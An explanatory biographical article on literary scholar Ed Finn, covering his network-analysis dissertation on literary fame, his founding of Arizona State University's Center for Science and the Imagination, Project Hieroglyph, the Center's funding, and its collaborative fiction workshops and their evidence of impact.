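# Ed Finn: Education, Career and Books

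## From Princeton and journalism to a Stanford doctorate on literary fame

Ed Finn is a literary scholar and former journalist whose work combines fields that universities usually keep in separate departments. He first measured how readers talk about novels, in a doctoral dissertation on how writers become famous. He has since written about how algorithms affect culture, and since 2012 he has directed Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, which opened that year and where scientists and fiction writers make books together.

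According to his CV, Finn graduated summa cum laude from Princeton in 2002 with an A.B. in comparative literature and certificates (roughly, minors) in applications of computing, creative writing and European cultural studies. He worked at Time, Slate and Popular Science before graduate school, according to Hieroglyph's *Ed Finn*, a profile on the website of a science fiction project he co-edited, and a biography from the podcast Night White Skies. Neither gives dates, job titles or articles for his journalism. He received an M.A. in English from Stanford in 2007, so he probably did this work in the first few years after Princeton. He completed his Ph.D., also in English at Stanford, in 2011.

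### The question behind the dissertation

Finn wanted to know how a very few novelists manage to sell in every airport and also get respectful criticism and special editions, as he explained in ASU Libraries' *Faculty Profile Interview Series* (2012). His leading example was Toni Morrison, a Nobel laureate whose books also sold very well.

Finn's dissertation, *The social lives of books* (2011), approached the question through four American novelists. The first chapter is about Thomas Pynchon, who has avoided publicity for decades, and the second is about Morrison. The third pairs two younger writers, David Foster Wallace and Junot Díaz. Stanford's library record lists Ursula Heise as primary adviser, and Franco Moretti and "Turner, Frederick W, 1937-" as the other two. The last entry may be a cataloguing error for Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford.

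A change in how people buy books made the project possible. A purchase in a shop used to leave no record that a scholar could study. By the late 2000s, Amazon was storing millions of customer reviews and showing shoppers which books other customers had bought together. Readers were also recommending titles to one another on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their own books. Finn treated these reviews, purchases and recommendations as evidence of taste.

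Moretti had coined the term "distant reading" for studying patterns across hundreds or thousands of texts instead of reading a few closely. Finn applied the idea to what people write about novels, and mostly used close reading for the novels themselves. To find the patterns, he used network analysis, a method from sociology that treats things as points and their connections as links, then studies how the links are arranged. This kind of work belongs to the digital humanities, a field that uses computational methods to study literature and culture, and also studies how digital tools change culture. Finn told ASU Libraries that he considered himself a digital humanist and cared most about how the tools were changing the way people read.

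In *Becoming Yourself*, a paper on Wallace, Finn (2011) credits James English's work on literary prizes and Mark McGurl's on university writing programs, but objects that prizes and writing programs are small, exclusive worlds. He argues that to see how a reputation spreads, one has to look at the open market, where the general public chooses. From a third scholar, John Guillory, Finn took the idea that lists, such as syllabuses and critics' selections of great novels, make a literary canon, the set of works a culture treats as essential. Finn describes a network as a list in two dimensions.

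### Turning reviews into a network

The procedure changed a little from author to author, but its main steps stayed the same:

1. Collect the reviews. Finn took professional ones from national newspapers and magazines that covered fiction regularly, and customer reviews from Amazon, whose archive goes back to 1996.
2. Make a dictionary of names. Software called MorphAdorner, from Northwestern University, helped to find the authors, titles and characters that reviewers mention, and Finn extended the list by hand.
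3. Count the pairs. A script went through every review and recorded a link whenever two names from the dictionary stood in the same paragraph.
4. Draw the network, with names as points and shared paragraphs as links. Pairs that recur get a thicker line.
5. Map the recommendations separately. Another script opened one book's Amazon page, noted the first ten titles under "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought", opened those ten pages, and so on to three levels. That allows at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 links.
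6. Compare the critics' network, the customers' network and the recommendations.

The script counted connections between names by paragraph. It could not match "this book" or "the author" to a name in an earlier sentence, so counting by sentence would have missed many real connections. Counting by whole review would have linked names that appear far apart.

In an invented three-paragraph review of *Beloved*, Morrison's best-known novel, the first paragraph names Morrison and *Beloved*. The second names Morrison, *Beloved* and William Faulkner, the Mississippi novelist of an earlier generation. The third names Morrison and the writer Toni Cade Bambara. The script records the pair Morrison–*Beloved* twice, and Morrison–Faulkner, *Beloved*–Faulkner and Morrison–Bambara once each. It doesn't link Faulkner and Bambara because they never share a paragraph. The link between Morrison and her own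 novel is obvious. Finn was looking for links like the one between Morrison and Faulkner, which helps readers place her among other writers and gains weight if other reviewers make it too.

Finn then ranked the names by what network analysts call prestige. In a review network, a name's prestige is the number of links it has. Here Morrison has three, *Beloved* and Faulkner have two each, and Bambara has one. In a recommendation network, one page can point to another without a link back, so a book's prestige is the number of pages that point to it.

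The real data on *Beloved* support the example. Finn found that in July 2011 its Amazon recommendations led to nine books by other authors, including Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, *Hamlet*, *The Scarlet Letter*, *Heart of Darkness* and *Perrine's Sound and Sense*, an introduction to poetry. The poetry textbook suggests that many of the people buying *Beloved* were students.

### Classrooms, a television book club and two kinds of reviewer

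School mattered a great deal. Finn told ASU Libraries that "English", "A.P. lit." (the advanced high school course) and "teacher" were among the strongest clusters of words in Morrison's Amazon reviews. People were reading Morrison in class, alongside Faulkner and Hemingway. Her links also extended well beyond African American writing, to Leslie Marmon Silko's *Ceremony*, Hawthorne, Twain, Dostoevsky and Joyce. Díaz seemed to be becoming a classroom author too. His novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, about a Dominican American family and the dictator Rafael Trujillo, came out in 2007. In October 2011 Finn searched American university websites for syllabi that mention Díaz and got 396 hits in one file format and 93 in another. These totals are only a rough gauge, because such searches also pick up documents that aren't syllabi.

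The other big influence on Morrison's readership was Oprah's Book Club, which Oprah Winfrey ran through her television show. Morrison worked at it, recording one of her novels as an audiobook and cutting the text so that busy mothers and commuters could get through it. In the interview, Finn ranked the film of *Beloved* well below the Book Club as a source of new readers, but he put no figure on the Club's effect, so the evidence is weaker than for schools. In *The Social Lives of Books*, a conference abstract on Morrison, Finn (2010) had proposed to map the Club's own discussions if time and the Club's cooperation allowed. The abstract describes work in progress and gives no count of reviews.

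For Wallace, the most telling result was that critics and customers linked his fiction to different books. Professional reviewers kept returning to an older generation of experimental novelists, especially Pynchon, John Barth and Don DeLillo. Nearly half of the books by other writers in the critics' network date from before 1980. Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow* had links to 14 books there, second only to Wallace's own novel *Infinite Jest*, with 17. More than 400 readers had reviewed *Infinite Jest* on Amazon, and they mentioned *Ulysses*, *Moby-Dick* and *Les Misérables*. They also repeatedly brought up *Hamlet*, the source of the title, and used it to help each other through a confusing plot. Critics rarely mentioned it. Wallace wrote all four of the most prestigious books in the customers' network, but only two of the top four in the critics' network. Finn reads this as a sign that ordinary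 readers were placing Wallace among the classics while critics treated him as a postmodernist, and the networks support that much.

The two groups agreed more about Díaz. Finn collected 22 professional articles, averaging 1,294 words, and 613 Amazon reviews, averaging just under 166, so the Amazon reviews contain about three and a half times as much text in total. The most prominent names were the same in both networks, and Trujillo was near the center of each. Amazon reviewers also linked Díaz closely to J. R. R. Tolkien, whose villains the novel uses to explain the dictator to readers who know no Dominican history.

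The recommendations were far less steady. In early December 2010, the links from *Oscar Wao* led to prizewinning bestsellers such as *The Road* and *Olive Kitteridge*. Two Caribbean classics had appeared by the end of the month, and books by Morrison and DeLillo by February 2011. When Finn kept only the links that lasted through several monthly scans, Díaz was at the edge of a group of Latina and Caribbean writers that included Julia Alvarez and Sandra Cisneros. On LibraryThing, the most prestigious book in the surrounding network was *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and *Oscar Wao* had 11% of its score. But only ten users had supplied the suggestions for *Oscar Wao*, so they were closer to a reading group than to a broad public.

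In the dissertation, Finn draws a general model of literary fame from these cases. In this model, readers who now discuss books publicly and at length expect authors to respond in some way, and successful younger writers build that awareness into their work. Wallace and Díaz both made their own lives part of their style. Finn told ASU Libraries that Pynchon's kind of anonymity was no longer possible for a new writer.

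### How far the method can be trusted

The general model is the weakest part. All four authors had already succeeded when Finn chose them, so their networks can show what fame looks like, but learning what produces it would also require studying writers who did similar things and stayed obscure. Finn had seen the need for comparison early. In *Cultural Capital in the Digital Era*, his 2009 plan for the Pynchon study, he proposed matching each Pynchon book with five to ten novels of similar date, style and reception. Because sales figures are so hard to get, he planned to track scholarly citations, library holdings and used copies for sale, which he called "several imperfect measures". In the Wallace paper two years later, he used only three other novelists for comparison, all of them celebrated.

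Even Finn's comparison of Wallace with other novelists is shaky. He argues that Wallace was unusual because buyers of one Wallace book were directed to other Wallace books, while a single scan of Richard Powers's *Gold Bug Variations* showed links to seven books by other writers, Morrison's *Beloved* nine, and Jonathan Franzen's *Freedom* four. But the Wallace map kept only titles that appeared consistently across four scans, and such a filter would reduce any writer's outside links. Finn notes that Franzen's count had been as high as nine at another time. The tight cluster around Wallace may well be real, but the counts do not establish how exceptional it was.

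A different problem with the review networks is that one long list of books can distort them. A paragraph that names *n* books produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so a critic who lists ten titles in one paragraph creates 45 links. One paragraph in a *Chicago Tribune* review of *Infinite Jest* accounts for a whole cluster of long postmodern novels in the critics' network, and a single article in *Time* produced another cluster. With only 22 professional pieces on Díaz, one long list could distort the results there too. Amazon reviews are less vulnerable because there are so many of them, but a review of 166 words may well be one paragraph, in which case every name in it links to every other.

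The script also ignored tone, so "Wallace owes a debt to Shakespeare" and "Wallace and Shakespeare have nothing in common" each count as one link. Finn argued that either sentence puts the two writers side by side in the reader's mind. That is a fair defense when the subject is canon-making, since a syllabus can also pair two books to contrast them. But the networks record only which writers people compare, not whether people admire them.

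Amazon's users were richer, better educated and less likely to be Hispanic than American internet users in general, which matters a good deal for a study of Díaz. Reviewers did not have to show that they had bought the book, some authors praised themselves or attacked rivals, and publishers could reportedly pay for a place among the recommendations. Finn discussed most of these problems openly. He also labelled some of his explanations as guesswork, such as the idea that film adaptations explain why Alice Hoffman's *Practical Magic* kept appearing next to *Infinite Jest*. In the 2012 interview he called the dissertation's digital research "very primitive" and compared it to one core sample from a very broad field. He wanted better tools and wider conversations to try them on. The contrast between critics and customers seems the safest finding, because it rests on what hundreds of people wrote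 and doesn't depend on a theory of fame.

Stanford's English department gave the dissertation its Alden Prize in 2012, according to Finn's CV. By then he had moved to Arizona State University, where his interest in Amazon's recommendation software later grew into a book about algorithms. The Wallace and Morrison studies came out as chapters in edited collections in 2012, and an article on Díaz followed in 2013. After Finn became director of the Center, Hieroglyph still described "The Social Lives of Books" as his current book project, but his CV lists no book of that title.

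## Founding the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University

The Center grew out of an argument that began before Finn worked at Arizona State. In early 2011 the novelist Neal Stephenson, author of *Snow Crash*, spoke at the Future Tense conference in Washington. Future Tense is also a program on technology and society that the university runs with the think tank New America and the magazine *Slate*. Stephenson recalled in *Innovation Starvation*, an essay published later that year, that he began with the decline of crewed spaceflight and moved on to energy. He complained that the United States could no longer carry out very large projects. The country still ran on oil almost forty years after the 1973 oil shock, and his own city, Seattle, was painting bicycle lanes while a plan for a rail line across Lake Washington was blocked. Michael Crow, the university's president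 and another speaker, answered that science fiction writers were "the ones who've been slacking off". Crow thought that scientists and engineers were ready to work, but that writers had stopped giving them big ideas.

Accounts differ on who brought up gloomy fiction. In *A Place Where Science and Science Fiction Can Be of One Mind*, a *New York Times* article, Markoff (2012) reports that Stephenson complained onstage about dystopian novels. Stephenson's essay mentions only space and energy at that point. A *Smithsonian* article reposted in Project Hieroglyph's *CSI in Smithsonian Magazine* describes him as surprised when the audience blamed writers. Stephenson's account is probably more reliable, since he wrote it within months. If so, Crow did a lot to shift the complaint from engineering to fiction.

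Stephenson left the conference with two theories. He thought the first, that science fiction draws young people into science, was true and fairly obvious. The second, which he called the Hieroglyph Theory, was that a good story gives a complete and plausible picture of some invention in use, and the picture becomes a symbol that everyone in a field recognizes, like Isaac Asimov's robots. A large laboratory may employ hundreds of people who each see only a small part of a problem. If they share a picture of the goal, they can coordinate with fewer meetings and less management. The essay gives no example of a laboratory that worked this way.

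### From proposal to launch

Finn spent 2011–12 at Arizona State as a University Innovation Fellow. In the fall of 2011, Stephenson started Project Hieroglyph, an effort to get optimistic science fiction written, and it soon partnered with the university. By the following spring, Crow had spoken about a "proposed" Center at Solve for X, a conference organized by Google's X lab. The Hieroglyph post reporting this begins by mentioning that "Ed" had asked its author to track press coverage, so Finn was probably already working on the project.

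The Center opened on September 24, 2012, in a new science building on the Tempe campus. Crow and Finn took part in a launch discussion called "Building Better Dreams", according to ASU News' *ASU launches Center for Science and the Imagination* (2012). The discussion also included Brian David Johnson, a futurist at the chip maker Intel, and Elizabeth Marincola, president of the Society for Science & the Public, which runs science competitions for students.

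Who founded the Center depends on what "founded" means. Markoff wrote that Crow took steps to establish it "with funds from the president's office". A day later, Physics Today's *Creative science center established in Arizona* (2012) called it the "brainchild" of Crow and Stephenson, but this item summarizes the *Times* article, so it adds little independent evidence. The university's launch statement, ASU News' *Center for Science and the Imagination launches at ASU*, reports only that Finn "has been appointed director". Finn himself used the words "When I founded the Center" in his essay *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (2025).

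These accounts are mostly compatible. Crow had the authority and the money to set up the Center. The case for Stephenson is weaker, because he started the argument and Hieroglyph, but none of these accounts mentions him helping to set up the Center. Finn has run it from the first day and may well have helped to plan it during the fellowship, although the 2012 reports don't describe his work that year. "Founding director", the title on Finn's CV, is accurate. "I founded" is fair for the person who built up the staff and programs, but it leaves out Crow's decision and money.

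### Connective tissue and thoughtful optimism

Arizona State already had many research groups working on science and society, so Finn described the Center in Phoenix New Times' *Center for Science and the Imagination to Launch* as "a sort of connective tissue" between them. The Center stayed small. In 2013–14, its second full year, it had four full-time staff and relied on professors, students and writers based elsewhere, according to its *Annual Report 2013/14* (2014).

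The staff ran writing workshops for engineering students and held six evenings with dinner, a science fiction television episode and a talk with experts. They also helped stage Emerge, a festival of possible futures that the university had first held in March 2012, before the Center opened. In March 2014, Emerge drew 7,000 people to a gravel lot in downtown Phoenix, where clowns and aerialists performed with an industrial robot. The annual report includes attendance figures but no evidence on whether the events changed how visitors thought about the future.

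The Center called its outlook "thoughtful optimism", by which Finn meant a course between sunny utopias and apocalypse. "Let's use the nightmares and the dreams together", he said on public radio, as quoted in ASU News' *Imagining possible worlds with sci-fi*. Joey Eschrich, the Center's editor and program manager, had undergraduates start a catalog of older examples from novels, films, games and music. But the launch statement promised "techno-optimistic" visions from Hieroglyph. Unlike a thoughtful optimist, who can doubt that a new machine will help, a techno-optimist generally expects it to, and reviewers later objected to that expectation.

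Besides Hieroglyph, the Center began with Tomorrow Project USA, part of an Intel program that used fiction to start conversations about technology. The Center ran a worldwide writing competition for college students on "green dreams" and sustainable futures. It planned to give away a book of the winning work at Emerge in early 2013, but the book, *Cautions, Dreams & Curiosities*, came out that October. Finn edited its "Green Dreams" section and co-edited four more Intel anthologies with G. Pascal Zachary in 2014 and 2015.

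### Hieroglyph and the 20-kilometer tower

Hieroglyph asked well-known writers for stories about large projects that people could finish within about fifty years. Stephenson's one rule was "no hackers, no hyperspace and no holocaust". He excluded hackers because they play with existing systems instead of building new ones, and hyperspace because it is magic. He hoped a young engineer would read a story and think that, if work started now, the thing it described might exist by the time they retired.

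The project paired writers with researchers. Cory Doctorow worked with Kip Hodges, who led the university's school of earth and space exploration, on a story about sending 3D printers to the moon to make things from moon dust. Lee Konstantinou, who had co-edited the book containing Finn's chapter on David Foster Wallace, worked with the roboticist Srikanth Saripalli to write about drones. Writers could also post unfinished work on a website where researchers, students and the public commented on it.

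Stephenson worked with Keith Hjelmstad, a structural engineer at Arizona State, on the project's pilot. Stephenson asked whether anyone could build a steel tower 20 kilometers high, about 24 times the height of the Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building. Rockets launched from the top could carry roughly twice the usual payload. The idea came from a paper by Geoffrey Landis, a scientist who also writes science fiction.

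Hjelmstad explains the engineering in Project Hieroglyph's *Structural Design of the Tall Tower*. Suppose first that there is no wind. Each slice of the tower must hold up everything above it, including the steel, so the slices get thicker toward the ground. The weight of steel needed is

W = P(e^µ − 1)

where P is the load at the top and µ is the weight of a cubic meter of steel times the tower's height, divided by the strength of the steel. To hold up a Burj Khalifa, which weighs half a million tonnes, the tower would need about 5 million tonnes of steel. That is ten times the load, which implies that µ is about 2.4. Doubling the height would double µ and raise the multiple from 10 to about 120.

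Wind makes the problem far harder, because the tower would stand in the jet stream. Hjelmstad assumed a peak wind speed of about 90 meters per second, or 200 miles per hour, two-thirds of the way up. He gave the tower a base of about 25 square kilometers, a narrow neck where the wind is strongest and a wider top. A computer model with about a thousand steel members then added material where stress was high and removed it where stress was low. The resulting design needed about 250 million tonnes of steel, fifty times the figure for a Burj Khalifa in still air.

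Stephenson had imagined each large member as a truss of smaller members, themselves made of still smaller ones, as in the Eiffel Tower. This would let builders lift the pieces, and he expected the wind to blow through the gaps. But Hjelmstad found that every extra level of subdivision exposes more steel to the wind, so the main members would probably need smooth covers.

In 2013 Stephenson told BBC reporter Leo Kelion that he and Hjelmstad had "hit the pause button" to study the wind again. Kelion reported early estimates of up to 985 million tonnes of steel and up to $1 trillion, and put the jet stream at more than 310 miles per hour. Wind force grows with the square of speed, so that speed alone would more than double the load in Hjelmstad's model. One researcher calculated that holding the tower steady would take about 700 rocket engines like those that launched the Apollo missions. Hjelmstad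 said the tower was "theoretically" possible, but he had no method for building it or for joining its largest members, and some of the lowest braces would be longer than any existing bridge span.

The tower only partly supports Crow's idea that fiction should supply engineers with things to build. It started in a technical paper, and Stephenson's contribution was to make an engineer take it seriously. Hjelmstad told Siegelbaum (2014), in *Project Hieroglyph*, another BBC report, that he couldn't stop thinking about it, and the work raised real questions about how air moves through such a structure. Stephenson got accurate 3D models of his own invention for the first time in a thirty-year career. The collaboration is a good example of a novelist and an engineer helping each other, but both men were describing their own project, and the tower hasn't been built.

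### The anthology and its critics

Finn and Kathryn Cramer, a science fiction editor and critic, edited the resulting anthology, *Hieroglyph: Stories and Visions for a Better Future*, which William Morrow published in September 2014. Each of its seventeen stories has an author's note on the research and conversations behind it. Stephenson's story about building the tower comes near the beginning. Bruce Sterling's story, near the end, is set centuries later, when religions have formed around the tower.

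Publishers Weekly's *Hieroglyph* (2015) was enthusiastic and called the science and narrative in Stephenson's story "perfectly blended". Matthew Snyder disagreed in a much longer review, Los Angeles Review of Books' *Hieroglyph*, where he found the story's characters incidental to the steel. He also objected that both Stephenson and Gregory Benford leave the future to heroic billionaires and treat governments only as obstacles. He noted that writers from the Global South, the Middle East and Asia were largely absent, and that the book relied too much on "hard" science fiction, the kind most concerned with technical accuracy. He wanted more stories about how people might share power and wealth.

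Snyder still ranked the anthology with the best in the genre. His favorite story was Karl Schroeder's "Degrees of Freedom", in which Canada's First Nations use augmented reality to make decisions together after the government reaches a standstill. So he objected to a particular kind of optimism, and found a better kind in the same book. Konstantinou worried at first that the project would "white-wash negative aspects of our reality", but came to see the stories as a way for readers to think hard about problems, though as a contributor he is not a neutral judge.

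### Finn's posts at the university

The dates in this table come from Finn's CV.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2011–12 | University Innovation Fellow |
| 2012– | Founding director of the Center |
| 2012–18 | Assistant professor, School of Arts, Media and Engineering and Department of English |
| 2013, 2014, 2017–22 | Co-director, Emerge |
| 2014– | Co-director, Imagination and Climate Futures Initiative |
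| 2015– | Academic director, Future Tense |
| 2018–19 | Associate professor, same school and department |
| 2019– | Associate professor, School for the Future of Innovation in Society and School of Arts, Media and Engineering |

In 2019, Finn exchanged his post in English for one in a school concerned with technology and society, keeping only an affiliation with the English department. The School of Arts, Media and Engineering became The GAME School, for games, arts, media and engineering, in 2025, according to ASU News' *The GAME School expands to LA with new degree* (2026). A recent biography of Finn uses the new name, while the Center's profile uses the old one. Both still list him as an associate professor and the Center's founding director.

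### Who pays

Crow's office paid to start the Center, and outside grants have since paid for many of its projects. The Center lists NASA, the National Science Foundation, Intel, Google, the World Bank and several private foundations among its supporters. Finn's CV lists 23 research awards worth about $8.8 million in total. Two of them, one from an intelligence agency and one for a project on *Frankenstein*, account for nearly four-fifths of the money. Eleven are for $50,000 or less.

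Finn led three typical grants as principal investigator. Intel gave $102,500 in 2013–14 for Sprint Beyond the Book, in which teams wrote three books about the future of publishing, each in two or three days. NASA gave $140,000 in 2015–16 for work on commercial spaceflight, and a collection of space stories and essays followed in 2017. The ClimateWorks Foundation gave $98,393 for a climate project that ran from 2021 to 2023.

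The intelligence award was much larger, and Finn was one of its co-principal investigators. It came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the US government. It funded research on how climate change might cause political unrest through shortages of water, food and energy. The Center's annual report lists the award as $20 million over five years. The CV lists $3,993,560 for 2014–15, which is almost exactly a fifth of that and so probably the first year's share. The money went to a university-wide partnership, so most of it probably did not go to the Center. The Center's role was to develop "geo-narratives", interactive stories that combine maps with research on water and energy.

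The annual report's description of that work ends with "Approved for public release" and a case number, so apparently someone had to clear the text before the Center could print it. None of the Center's fiction carries a comparable sign of control, and Intel evidently didn't require optimistic stories, since one of the Intel anthologies is titled *Dark Futures*. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in the choice of subject. NASA paid for stories about commercial spaceflight, and a writer who thought it a waste of money would have been an awkward fit.

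The Center has many sponsors, which keeps it from depending too heavily on any one of them. But most of the grants last only a year or two, so Finn has to keep finding subjects that someone will pay for. The university also has an interest in the work, because *Hieroglyph* brought the research of Hjelmstad, Hodges and Saripalli, who all worked at Arizona State, to the attention of the *New York Times* and the BBC.

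## How the Center turns workshops into books

Hieroglyph paired individual writers with researchers. For later books, the Center usually put whole teams in a room together for a day or more. Eschrich and Finn (2026), in *Revisiting Collaborative Imagination through a Zoefuturistic Lens*, count more than a dozen collections of speculative fiction since 2012. Finn calls the approach collaborative imagination and wrote about it as a method in a 2021 article in *Futures* with Ruth Wylie, an education researcher who now directs the Center with him.

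### A solar-powered Phoenix, step by step

In his 2025 essay, Finn gives an example of a workshop premise in which a city like Phoenix has switched to renewable energy by 2050, with large, centralized installations inside the city. He doesn't say whether the premise led to a story, but it closely fits Cooper's *For the Snake of Power*, from the Center's 2019 book *The Weight of Light*.

The organizers begin by choosing people who wouldn't normally work together, such as engineers, social scientists, artists and fiction writers. One team for *Cities of Light*, a 2021 sequel about four American cities, had a science fiction author, a painter, an energy researcher, a transportation geographer, a public artist and a battery engineer. Finn wants this mixture because he thinks specialization gives everyone an excuse not to think about the whole result. For example, an engineer can leave ethics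 to a philosopher who can't read the datasheet.

Each team then chooses the big ideas that will shape its future. Finn wants them to come from the "adjacent possible", the worlds people could reach from today's science and society. A solar-powered Phoenix qualifies because solar panels already exist. ASU News' *Authors, artists explore solar futures in new anthology* (2019) lists some of the design questions behind *The Weight of Light*, including whether to build in cities or in the countryside, and whether to use a few huge plants or many rooftops. These two choices give four combinations, and the book has four stories. Its contents page uses labels such as "Big Urban" and "Small Urban", so each team probably got one combination.

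Next, the team does the worldbuilding, working out a timeline, the important people, places and technologies, and the points of friction. In Cooper's story, for example, the technology is "the snake", a vast solar array that winds above the Phoenix canals. Rosa, the main character, helps maintain it for the local utility. Her grandmother died of heat in the "power wars" of 2032, when Rosa was seven, so Rosa would be about 25 in 2050. A dust storm has just broken parts of the snake, the next day's high will be 121 degrees Fahrenheit, and the power shortage is worse than the damage can explain.

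The friction comes from a contract in which the governor promised other cities a fixed amount of power, equal to 20% of the snake's full capacity, even in an emergency. If full capacity is 100 units and the storm cuts output to 90, the other cities still take 20, so Phoenix gets 70 instead of 80. It loses 12.5% of its supply although the array has lost only 10%, and its people are also using 7% more air conditioning in a hotter summer. Brownouts begin and people die. Rosa tells local reporters about the contract, and crowds gather under the snake to protest.

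Finn calls this kind of detail "speculative specificity". A plan for a solar array can leave open who owns the electricity, who pays for it and who goes without during a heat wave, but a writer who puts Rosa in that heat wave has to decide. Finn likes the idea, which he credits to Isaac Asimov and Frederik Pohl, that good science fiction imagines the traffic jam as well as the car. The contract in Cooper's story is a consequence of this kind. It lets readers who know nothing about power grids argue about whether a city should export electricity while its own residents are dying.

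Finally, the Center typically asks each participant for a story, an essay or a piece of art within a few weeks, and its staff edit the results into a book. In the Center's *The Weight of Light*, Cooper's story appears with an essay by Joshua Loughman on energy and society and another by Esmerelda Parker on designing a solar snake. The book lists four fiction writers, twelve essayists (including Finn and Wylie) and four illustrators. Joey Eschrich edited it with Clark Miller, who writes about the politics of energy. The digital edition is free.

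The novelist S.B. Divya took part in the workshop for *Cities of Light* in February 2020 and described it on a personal blog, in *Weight of Light* (Divya, 2020). Four teams met for two days with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. They heard talks from experts, toured the laboratory, brainstormed for hours and presented their progress to one another. Divya's team chose San Juan, partly because one member, a doctoral student, was Puerto Rican. By the end of the second day, Divya had a synopsis, the artist had a rough sketch and the experts had topics for their essays. The group shapes the premise and the plot, but each contributor does most of the work at home.

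### Other books and other ways of sharing the work

In Future Tense Fiction, a series the Center launched in 2016, much of the exchange between writers and experts happens after the story is written. The editors commission a story about the near future, an artist illustrates it, and an expert in policy or science writes a response about what it implies for the present. This format is easier to keep going than a workshop, but the expert can't correct the premise while the writer is still working it out. Finn, Eschrich and four others edited a book from the series, *Future Tense Fiction: Stories of Tomorrow*, in 2019. In 2024 the series moved to *Issues in Science and Technology*, a policy magazine connected with the National Academy of Sciences.

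*Frankenstein: Annotated for Scientists, Engineers, and Creators of All Kinds* (2017) prints Mary Shelley's 1818 text with notes and essays on the social and ethical side of scientific work. Finn edited it with his Arizona State colleagues David Guston and Jason Scott Robert. The book brings together the same mix of disciplines as the workshops, but its scholars interpret an existing story instead of imagining a new future.

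The book was part of a much larger project for the novel's bicentenary. Finn's CV lists a $2,999,999 National Science Foundation grant for the *Frankenstein* work, about a third of the research money on the CV. The project included Frankenstein200, which taught students through a story told across several media. Finn also wrote three papers with Wylie, Eschrich and the researcher Peter Nagy on what the Frankenstein myth means to working scientists.

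*Imagining Transmedia* (2024), a collection of essays that Finn co-edited, is about transmedia, the telling of a story across several media. The contributors examine how this blurring of media became the normal way to experience stories and how it has affected education, entertainment and political argument. The book is scholarly and much less connected to the workshop method than the solar books are.

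Finn and Eschrich returned to invented futures in *Climate Imagination: Dispatches from Hopeful Futures*, published by MIT Press in December 2025. According to the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Publications* page, the book's stories are about resilient communities, are based on real science, and come from contributors around the world. Eschrich, the Center's managing editor, has worked on nearly all of these projects and co-edited many of the books. Wylie has run workshops and done much of the research on learning. The public usually sees Finn's name first, but the method depends heavily on Eschrich and Wylie.

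The Center has also used this method on subjects far from engineering. In the spring of 2023, it held a workshop on the future of the symphony orchestra with musicians, music educators, fiction writers, a civil engineer and specialists in public health and learning. Four groups considered the orchestra as a game, a public good, a network and a piece of infrastructure. For the infrastructure group, Karen Lord wrote "Take Three", about a rigid cellist in an age when humans speak to extraterrestrials through music. The story has three endings, none of which works out perfectly for him. The book, *Sound Systems*, came out in 2025.

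*Visions, Ventures, Escape Velocities* (2017), a NASA-funded space collection edited by Finn and Eschrich, includes an unflattering view of private business in orbit. In Carter Scholz's story "Vanguard 2.0", a technician who clears orbital debris for a billionaire suspects that the man wants to put weapons in orbit.

### Evidence that it changes people

Finn says that the most important products of the workshops are people who come to see their work differently, rather than the books. Researchers could test this claim, but the Center hasn't done so systematically. In *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026) say that they are not assessing effectiveness and make no claims about specific effects on readers or policy. In the same passage, though, they offer to explain what makes the approach "distinctive and effective".

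The best measurements, from Frankenstein200, are mixed. In *Fostering science identity through transmedia storytelling*, Nagy, Mawasi and Wylie (2020) examined whether it helped learners see themselves as people who could do science. Their survey found no statistically significant effect. In the qualitative part of the study, many participants could imagine themselves as scientists afterward, which is encouraging, but some may already have been able to before they started.

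A second paper, *Increasing learners' self-efficacy beliefs and curiosity through a Frankenstein-themed transmedia storytelling experience* (Nagy, Mawasi and colleagues, 2022), presents the activity as a way to raise curiosity and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a student can become more curious and confident without starting to identify as a scientist. Finn and Wylie both co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an outside evaluation. Both papers are about students using a finished product, so they offer little evidence of how an engineer is affected by spending two days inventing a city with a novelist.

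The evidence that fiction gives experts new ideas is anecdotal. Finn's favorite case is Ryan Calo, a legal scholar who wrote the response to the first story in Future Tense Fiction, by Paolo Bacigalupi. Calo said that the story had "revealed an important connection in robotics law" that was new to him. The example is real and fairly specific, but Finn selected it from years of responses, and it doesn't show how often fiction gives experts ideas or whether this idea affected any law.

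Finn also describes a workshop he helped run for N Square, an organization that works to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. The policy experts at the workshop found it almost impossible to imagine a world without such weapons, even though many were working toward one. He compares this with research by Manjana Milkoreit, who found that people involved in the United Nations climate negotiations had few ideas of what success would look like beyond a lower temperature or carbon figure. Milkoreit is sympathetic to the Center and co-edited one of its anthologies of climate fiction, but the study was about the negotiators, not the Center.

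Both cases give good reason to think that experts need help imagining success, but they are much weaker evidence that workshops provide that help. After several years of working with futurists and writers, N Square reorganized itself around Horizon 2045, a project on global risks, and commissioned artists and policy experts to imagine a world without nuclear weapons. But the Center was only one of several groups involved, and N Square might have changed direction anyway.

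Measuring imagination is difficult partly because people disagree about whether anyone should do it. *Applied imagination* (2023) describes nine online discussions that Finn, Torrejon Capurro and colleagues organized in 2021, each with 4 to 12 participants and a host. Some participants thought that measurement was impossible, and others thought it was morally suspect because an institution's definition of imagination could exclude other cultures' ways of thinking. Teachers were more open to it, and most groups were more comfortable with indirect measures, such as counting the different solutions a team explores.

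A fairly simple experiment could test that last idea. The Center could set several mixed teams the same policy problem, then give half of them a worldbuilding workshop and the other half an ordinary meeting. Judges who didn't know which teams had attended the workshop could then count the distinct solutions each team proposed and the unintended consequences it noticed. One obstacle is that the method isn't very fixed. Eschrich, Finn and Wylie say their process varies between projects and even between contributors. In *Science fiction for hire?*, Marshall, Jennings and Anderton (2023) call fiction of this kind "creative futurism" and describe the wider field as a loose array of approaches without a clearly defined method.

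### Who is in the room, and whether prediction matters

A typical project has about 15 to 30 contributors, who tend to be richer than average and to come from universities and other prestigious institutions, as Eschrich, Finn and Wylie acknowledge. Light (2021) argues in *Collaborative speculation* that speculative design in general often serves the designer's interests more than the public's. The same criticism could be made of the Center. Cooper's story is about poor neighborhoods in Phoenix, and Divya's team had one Puerto Rican student to help it imagine San Juan. The books can still start a useful public discussion, as their editors intend, but they can't replace asking the residents.

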